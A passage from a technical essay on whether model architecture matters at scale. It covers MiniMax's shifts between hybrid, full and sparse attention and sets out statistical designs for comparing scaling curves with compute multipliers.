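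Several developers have settled on about the same mixture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* puts the median share of full-attention layers at a quarter in seven hybrids from 2026. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that the exact share matters little over a wide range, so some of this agreement is probably imitation rather than convergence on an optimum. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.66 with one linear layer per latent-attention layer, 5.65 with three and 5.70 with seven, but clearly worse with no linear layers (5.77) or fifteen (5.82).

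### MiniMax: away from linear attention, then away from full attention

MiniMax reached the opposite conclusion about linear attention. Its Text-01 model combined ordinary attention with Lightning Attention, a linear form with a fixed forgetting rate for each head. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) presented the same mechanism as a way to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning. MiniMax then returned to ordinary attention in all 62 layers of M2. MiniMax (2025) posted its reasons on Hugging Face on 30 October 2025, the day Moonshot published Kimi Linear.

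M2 uses full attention mainly because benchmarks had missed weaknesses in the hybrid alternative. Sun, M2's head of pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the Text-01 hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and MATH, but at a larger scale had clear deficits in reasoning that combines several facts. The team devised a measure of that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun could not say whether the measure would still predict real performance in a bigger model.

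Sun's other reasons concern software. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, which caused serious trouble in M1's reinforcement learning. It also lacked mature support for two standard ways to speed up a deployed model: prefix caching, which reuses computation on text the server has already processed, and speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts tokens for the main one to check. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that these are limits of current implementations, not of every efficient attention method.

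#### What MiniMax measured

M2's technical report compares full attention with a hybrid in which some attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. It gives no scores for a linear-attention version of M2. The scores in the last three rows were measured after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
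| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating with the help of a book in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| SWE-verified, repairing real software | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service in retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service in telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid matched full attention on short inputs but did much worse on long ones. Scores on individual agent tasks are less reliable. The hybrid gained 5 points on one part of τ²-Bench and lost 11 on another, and the report gives no spread across runs.

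The comparison also put the hybrid at a disadvantage. According to Sun, the team made the hybrid by continuing to train a full-attention model whose attention patterns for finding distant information had already formed, and the extra training could hardly change them. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, models that were hybrids from the start of training eventually matched full attention on long contexts, though they were thousands of times smaller than MiniMax's. MiniMax's result is therefore good evidence against converting a full-attention model late in training, but weaker evidence against the hybrid design itself.

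In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), a developer of hybrid models, objected that MiniMax had not said efficient attention had failed, although many people took M2 as proof that it had. M2 was a success, and Willison (2025), in *MiniMax M2 & Agent*, reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it as the best open-weight model at its release. MiniMax changed course again within eight months with M3, released in June 2026, which uses a new sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Company figures in Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) give speedups of 9.7 times for reading a prompt and 15.6 times for generating at a million tokens. Sparse attention can still look up individual past tokens, so it let MiniMax cut serving costs without returning to the fixed-size state.

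### General-purpose changes that mostly save compute

None of these changes, including expert routing and linear attention, builds in knowledge of a particular task or subject, such as mathematics or grammar. They do build in assumptions, such as that nearby tokens matter most or that a summary of the past is enough for most layers, but those assumptions are the same for code, conversation and legal documents.

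These architectural changes also mostly improve efficiency. Sparse experts reduce training and serving compute, while linear and sparse attention mainly reduce the cost of serving long contexts. Sun argues that with unlimited compute hardly anyone would bother with efficient attention, and calls the work on it "a race to save compute". The saving from linear attention depends on the length of the text. Sun puts the theoretical break-even point at a few thousand tokens, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) puts the speed advantage at about 8,000 tokens and above. The saving matters more now that agents work through long histories of code and tool output.

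These releases are therefore evidence against the claim that architecture stops mattering at scale. Companies with strong reasons to avoid needless risk have redesigned attention for a 1.16-fold gain in training and a severalfold gain in serving. But the releases, if anything, fit the narrower claim that task-specific design stops mattering, because developers did not add task-specific parts to these language models.

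### Why a common design need not be the best one

A developer with one chance at a run of this scale will prefer a design that has worked before, because failure is very expensive and, as Sun notes, optimisation problems often appear only at full size. Keeping ordinary attention is therefore weak evidence that it is best. Switching to another design is somewhat stronger evidence for that design, because the developer had to expect a gain large enough to justify the risk.

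Hardware and software favour attention as well. Sara Hooker named this effect in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, which argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Sun's account of M2 contains several examples. One is that many linear-attention designs are limited by memory access, even in training, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused.

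Prefix caching, which reuses stored results for the earlier part of a text, can greatly reduce the price of input, but recurrent models need different software for it. Ordinary attention stores each token separately, so a server can reuse the results for any earlier part of a text. A recurrent state mixes all the tokens together and cannot be wound back, so the server has to save copies at chosen points. Moonshot wrote new caching code for vLLM, a widely used serving program, to handle this in K3. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they are already cached, and reports that over 90% of input in coding work is cached. At 90%, the average price is $0.57, about a fifth of the price without caching.

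Unusual architectures may be getting easier to run efficiently. Moonshot reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level GPU programs that run each layer. If AI can write fast software for an unusual architecture, ordinary attention's head start will shrink.

Developers seldom publicise failed attempts. MiniMax described its sliding-window experiment in the October post because it had accidentally left the code in the M2 release and people asked why the model did not use it. Other developers have probably abandoned designs without saying so, so when a design is missing from deployed models, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody tried it or several companies tried it and dropped it.

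The pattern among open-weight models may not hold for the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose little about the architecture of their flagship models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two that outperformed K3 when K3 was released. These models may use similar hybrids, plainer attention or something unpublished.

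## What would count as a real test

Companies choose architectures based on serving cost and risk as well as accuracy, so released models are not enough to distinguish between the four versions of the claim. Researchers could test them in a controlled experiment by training a plain transformer and a specialised model at many compute budgets and comparing the two error curves.

The most useful number to read off those curves is the compute multiplier, *M*, which is the compute the plain model needs to reach a given error divided by the compute the rival needs to reach it. Each version of the claim predicts how *M* changes with scale.

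| Version | The two error curves | *M* as compute grows | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The gap shrinks to nothing | meet, then coincide | approaches 1 and stays there | *M* levels off above 1, or keeps falling below 1 |
| (b) The plain model overtakes | cross | falls through 1 and keeps falling | *M* stops falling at 1 or higher |
| (c) A constant factor remains | stay parallel on log axes | keeps one value above 1 | *M* rises or falls steadily |
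| (d) The right structure pays more | move apart | rises | *M* stays flat or falls |

A defender of (a) or (b) can always claim that the meeting point lies beyond the largest run, so the test is fair only if they name a level of compute in advance.

Version (a) also predicts no difference, which is what a weak experiment will find anyway. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) fitted how the best model size and dataset size grow with compute for two transformer variants. The difference between their exponents was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.073), but the confidence intervals around the curves were wide, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. To test version (a) properly, researchers should first set a margin, such as *M* between 0.9 and 1.1, and accept the version only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it at several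 consecutive budgets.

### How much range a slope needs

Suppose the true scaling exponents are 0.10 and 0.11, and random noise moves the error of each run by about 1%. Researchers train each architecture at five sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale over two decades of compute (a hundredfold range). The standard error of each fitted slope is

σ / √(sum of (x − average x)²)

Here σ is the noise and x is the natural logarithm of compute. The five sizes lie 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 decades from the middle, so the squared distances add up to 2.5. A decade is 2.303 units of natural log, so in those units the sum is 2.5 × 2.303², or about 13.3. Its square root is 3.64, which gives each slope a standard error of 0.01/3.64, or 0.0027. The difference between two slopes has a standard error √2 times as large, 0.0039, and the true difference of 0.010 is 2.6 times that.

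| Design, five sizes per architecture | Standard error of the difference | True difference in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decade, one run per size | 0.0078 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Two decades, one run per size | 0.0039 | 2.6 | 73% |
| Two decades, three runs per size | 0.0022 | 4.5 | 99% |
| Three decades, one run per size | 0.0026 | 3.9 | 97% |

The last column assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level and a noise level known in advance. If the researchers have to estimate the noise level from the scatter of the ten points, the 73% falls to about 57%.

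Extending the top of the range by a factor of ten takes roughly ten times as much compute, while running four seeds per size instead of one takes four times as much and halves the standard error. Adding seeds is therefore the way to estimate a slope more precisely with less compute, but only a wider range shows whether the line stays straight.

The 1% refers to the excess loss, the part above the irreducible floor, so a small amount of noise in the total loss can be a large fraction of the excess. The Tencent group's baseline loss changed by 0.015 when they switched chips. If the floor for their text were 1.9, their excess loss would be about 0.59, and the change would be 2.5% of it.

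#### Crossovers are harder to locate than slopes

If the architecture with the larger exponent is 5% behind in the middle of the two-decade range, the true crossover is at about 13 times the compute of the largest run. With one run per size, the 95% interval for the difference between the slopes is about 0.002 to 0.018, which puts the crossover anywhere from 1.6 times to more than 70 million times that compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) makes the general point that uncertainty about an exponent makes the forecast more uncertain in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs.

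#### Published intervals are too narrow

A fitted interval usually measures only how closely the points follow the line. Gundlach and colleagues report intervals of at most ±0.001 on exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, but they expect most of the uncertainty in their extrapolations to come from tuning, the assumed floor and the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls one of its error bars "essentially degenerate" because it comes from a fit to three points, which leaves almost no degrees of freedom.

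The choice of fitting method can also shift an exponent by more than its interval suggests. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh estimated EGNN's compute exponent in two ways from the same runs. Fitting the best loss at each budget gave 0.173 (interval 0.169 to 0.178), while a formula that adds separate power laws for parameters and data gave 0.195 (0.188 to 0.204). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that this two-part formula, which is common in the literature, often fits much worse than the alternatives.

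The best test of a scaling law is whether it predicts a run left out of the fit. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) did this test for CLIP and MaMMUT, two kinds of model that learn from images and their captions. The study covered 15 model configurations and 11 amounts of training data, from 1.28 million to 3 billion image-caption pairs. CLIP was better at small scale, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs on all three training datasets. MaMMUT also trains on an extra captioning task, so the crossover is not due to architecture alone.

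The fitted curves predicted that a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion pairs would reach 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, with an interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An earlier study had measured 79.2%. For MaMMUT with the same number of pairs, the curves predicted 82.0%, with an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model that Nezhurina and colleagues released scored 80.3%. Part of the shortfall is probably because the predictions assume fresh data, while both real models saw each pair about nine times. The intervals do not account for that difference in training conditions.

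### The wrong floor can create or hide a difference

Researchers cannot observe the irreducible loss directly. The next table uses three made-up models, trained with compute *C* from 1 to 100 units. The true floor is 2.0 for all of them:

- plain model: 2 + 1.5 × C^(−0.20)
- rival X: 2 + 1.0 × C^(−0.20)
- rival Y: 2 + 1.0 × C^(−0.32)

Each entry is the exponent that a researcher would calculate from the smallest and largest runs after subtracting the assumed floor.

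| Assumed floor | Plain model | Rival X | Rival Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| 1.8 | 0.164 | 0.151 | 0.223 |
| 2.0 (true) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 2.2 | 0.257 | 0.303 | 0.720 |

The plain model and rival X have the same true exponent, which is version (c). If the assumed floor is too low, the plain model seems to scale better, and the fit predicts a crossover that will never happen. If it is too high, rival X seems to scale better, which looks like version (d). Rival Y scales much better than the plain model, but a researcher who leaves out the floor gets exponents of 0.064 and 0.065 and sees no difference.

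A wrong floor makes the points bend away from a straight line, but the bend can be slight. With a floor of 2.2, rival X's error at *C* = 10 is 8% above the line through its two end points. With a floor of 0, the plain model's error at *C* = 10 is only 2% below the line through its own end points.

These errors are realistic. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues list earlier estimates for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01, partly because the datasets differ. The best loss any model has reached is an upper limit on the floor, but the floor may be well below it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from released models, and compares it with the 0.638 that Kimi K2's base model reached. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base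 model scored 0.682 on the same text, so its excess loss is about twice as large with a floor of 0.593 as with a floor of 0.638.

The compute multiplier avoids the problem within the measured range. Both architectures have the same loss floor on the same data, so researchers can compare the compute each needs to reach the same total loss without knowing the floor. In the example, the plain model reaches a loss of 2.95 with 10 units of compute and 2.60 with 100. Rival X needs 7.6 times less compute to reach either loss. Rival Y needs 8.4 times less to reach 2.95 and 20 times less to reach 2.60, so the multiplier correctly shows that its advantage grows. Researchers need a floor only to extrapolate beyond their largest run, and there they should report the result for several plausible floors.

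### Matching cost, tuning and data

#### Operations and hours

Models with similar parameter counts can need very different amounts of computation. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows this by varying the size of the patches into which a Vision Transformer cuts images. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the model has 86.5 million parameters and uses 78.5 billion operations per image. With patches of 64 by 64, it has 95.3 million parameters and uses 0.93 billion. Anyone matching the two versions on parameters would treat them as nearly equal, although the first needs 84 times as many operations.

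Comparing models at equal operation counts can also be unfair. Dehghani and colleagues describe a comparison in which the developers of Perceiver IO shrank BERT to 20 million parameters to match the compute of their own 425-million-parameter model. This left BERT too small to be a strong baseline. To avoid this, researchers should try several model sizes at each compute budget and compare the best one from each architecture.

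A test should also report *M* in hours as well as in operations, since some designs use current chips poorly.

#### Tuning

Most published comparisons used a training recipe developed for one of the architectures, which favours that architecture. A fair test gives each architecture the same number of trial runs over the same range of settings, and the paper reports that number.

Gundlach and colleagues' procedure is a useful template. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using 5% of the normal number of training tokens. They fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best rate at each width, then fitted a line that gives the best rate for any size.

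Short trials can mislead, though. Dehghani and colleagues show that an image network did better at first when its learning rate fell early, but finished well behind the same network on a longer schedule. The researchers should therefore repeat a few trials at full length. For the same reason, the loss halfway through a long run should not be used as the loss of a run half as long unless the learning rate is constant. Nezhurina and colleagues found the same trends with a constant learning rate, which let them use one run per model size and cut the compute by 98%.

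#### One data mix, with and without a shortage

Scaling exponents depend on the training data, so comparing two architectures requires training both on the same mix. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small decoder-only transformers on text from progressively simpler language models. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5. If two architectures were trained on different text, a researcher could mistake a difference caused by the data for an effect of architecture.

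The test also needs separate arms for scarce data and scarce compute. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, augmentation made up for missing symmetry when data was scarce but not when compute was scarce. A single sweep that mixes the two conditions could average a large benefit from built-in symmetry with no benefit.

### Choosing the scores before seeing them

A real test needs downstream tasks as well as loss, because models with almost equal loss can have very different skills. But the choice of tasks can also decide which model wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared the SuperGLUE scores of about 55 models, most of them transformer variants that Narang and colleagues had trained. The 70 possible sets of four from SuperGLUE's eight tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 different rankings of the top three or five models.

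On Long Range Arena, a set of tests for efficient transformers, leaving out a single task changed which model ranked first. The choice of tasks can also favour one kind of architecture. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to judge how two pieces of text relate to each other, which suits models whose attention can compare them directly.

In a fair test, researchers therefore fix the list of tasks before training and publish the score on each one as well as the average. At least some of the tasks should use data unlike the training mix, because a correct built-in assumption should help most where training examples are lacking.

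### The published studies against these conditions

Each study in the table trained its architectures on one data mix. A dash means the main results either do not meet the condition or do not address it.

| Study | Section | Decades of compute | Cost measure | Uncertainty given | Other skills or new datasets | Plain transformer against a strong rival | Data shortage tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
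| Tay and colleagues | Language, many sizes | 1.7 | operations | – | yes | partly | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, many sizes | just over 1 | operations | fit | – | partly | – |
| Beck and colleagues | Language, many sizes | 4.5 | operations | – | – | yes | partly |
| Bae and colleagues | Language, many sizes | 1.3 | operations | – | yes | yes | – |
| Qiao, Xu and colleagues | Language, many sizes | 2.7 | tokens | – | partly | yes | partly |
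| Brehmer and colleagues | Images and molecules | 3 | operations | fit | – | yes | yes |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Images and molecules | about 2 | operations and hours | fit | – | – | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Language, fixed size | under 1 | operations | seeds | yes | – | – |
| Shen and colleagues | Forecasting, one dataset | one size | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Forecasting, one recipe | one size | parameters | – | yes | partly | – |
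| Hartl and colleagues | Forecasting, one recipe | 1.9, in parameters | parameters | – | yes | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Deployed models | under 1 | operations | – | yes | partly | – |

No study meets every condition. Brehmer and colleagues come closest, but they used simulated collisions and did not match hardware time. The two most important gaps are in force fields, where Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had no working plain transformer, and in forecasting, where Hartl and colleagues did not include a transformer.

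### A forecasting experiment

The missing forecasting test is cheap. Researchers would train three architectures:

- a plain decoder-only transformer;
- an xLSTM model like TiRex, the strongest recurrent design;
- a state-space model with FlowState's equivariance to the sampling rate, which is the closest thing forecasting has to a built-in symmetry.

All three would use the clean version of Wen and colleagues' public and synthetic data, cut into patches of 16 values. The five sizes would run from 1 million to 100 million parameters, and each model would train on 100 patches per parameter. The largest would therefore train on 10 billion patches, or about 160 billion values, which is fewer than the 230 billion in the public collection. At six operations per parameter per patch, training compute would run from 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, a 10,000-fold range.

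The largest run takes about eight hours on a GPU that sustains 2 × 10^14 operations per second. Running five seeds of all three architectures at every size would take about 140 GPU-hours at that rate. The actual total will be several times higher, because small models and recurrent models use GPUs inefficiently and tuning takes extra runs.

Forecasting error falls slowly with scale, so a little noise in the error creates large uncertainty about *M*. The relative uncertainty in *M* is roughly the relative noise in the error divided by the exponent relating error to compute. Two runs of one PatchTST-FM configuration suggest that CRPS varies by about 0.6% between runs. If CRPS falls with compute about as fast as it fell with size in Hartl and colleagues' xLSTM runs, the exponent is only 0.017, and a single run would determine the equivalent compute to within about 40% at best. With five seeds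 and a line fitted through all five sizes, the 95% interval for *M* at the smallest or largest size would extend by a factor of about 1.4 in each direction.

The researchers would score the models on GIFT-Eval, on TIME and on artificial series with simple trends and cycles. In the data-shortage arm, they would train on 1% of the real series for many passes. The plain transformer would also train on randomly resampled copies, as a fair test of whether augmentation can replace the built-in equivariance.

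### A language experiment

In language, the strongest rival to the plain decoder-only transformer is a design that saves compute. Researchers would compare the plain transformer with a hybrid that has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of ordinary attention. They would train both on the same text in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

The test would use seven training budgets, half an order of magnitude apart, from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the models would range from about 290 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens to about 9 billion parameters trained on 180 billion. At budgets up to 10^21, the researchers would try three model sizes to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters for each architecture, then use that ratio at the larger budgets. Training both architectures with three seeds each would take about 73,000 GPU-hours at a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations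 per second, before tuning. That is a large project for a university, but the largest budget in Beck and colleagues' sweep was more than eight times the largest one here.

Language loss falls faster with compute than forecasting error does. If reruns vary by 0.4%, roughly what the Tencent group's change of chips implies, the 95% interval for *M* would be about ±10% at either end of the range. The downstream tests should include long-text copying and looking up facts in the prompt, where hybrids and plain transformers have differed most, as well as code and multiple-choice exams. In the data-shortage arm, all models would train repeatedly on the same 5 billion tokens.

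The table shows the result each version predicts when data is plentiful. It assumes the plain forecaster starts out needing eight times the compute of its best rival, which corresponds to an error about 3.5% higher. For language, it assumes a starting factor of 1.7, in line with the published sweeps.

| Version | *M* in forecasting | *M* in language |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | falls from 8 to between 0.7 and 1.4 by the second-largest size and stays there | falls from 1.7 to between 0.9 and 1.1 by 10^21 FLOPs and stays there |
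| (b) | falls below 0.7 at the largest size and is still falling | falls below 0.9 by 10^22 FLOPs and is still falling |
| (c) | stays between about 6 and 11 | stays between about 1.5 and 1.9 |
| (d) | rises above 11 | rises above 1.9 |

Measuring *M* in hours may support a different version than measuring it in operations. If the plain transformer needs more operations by a constant factor but takes the same number of hours, then (c) holds for the architectures, while a developer buying today's chips would see no difference. The researchers should also run the largest size last, after publishing their prediction for it. If a fit to the smaller sizes misses the largest run by more than its interval allows, the curves may bend, and none of the four versions should count as confirmed beyond the range of the data.
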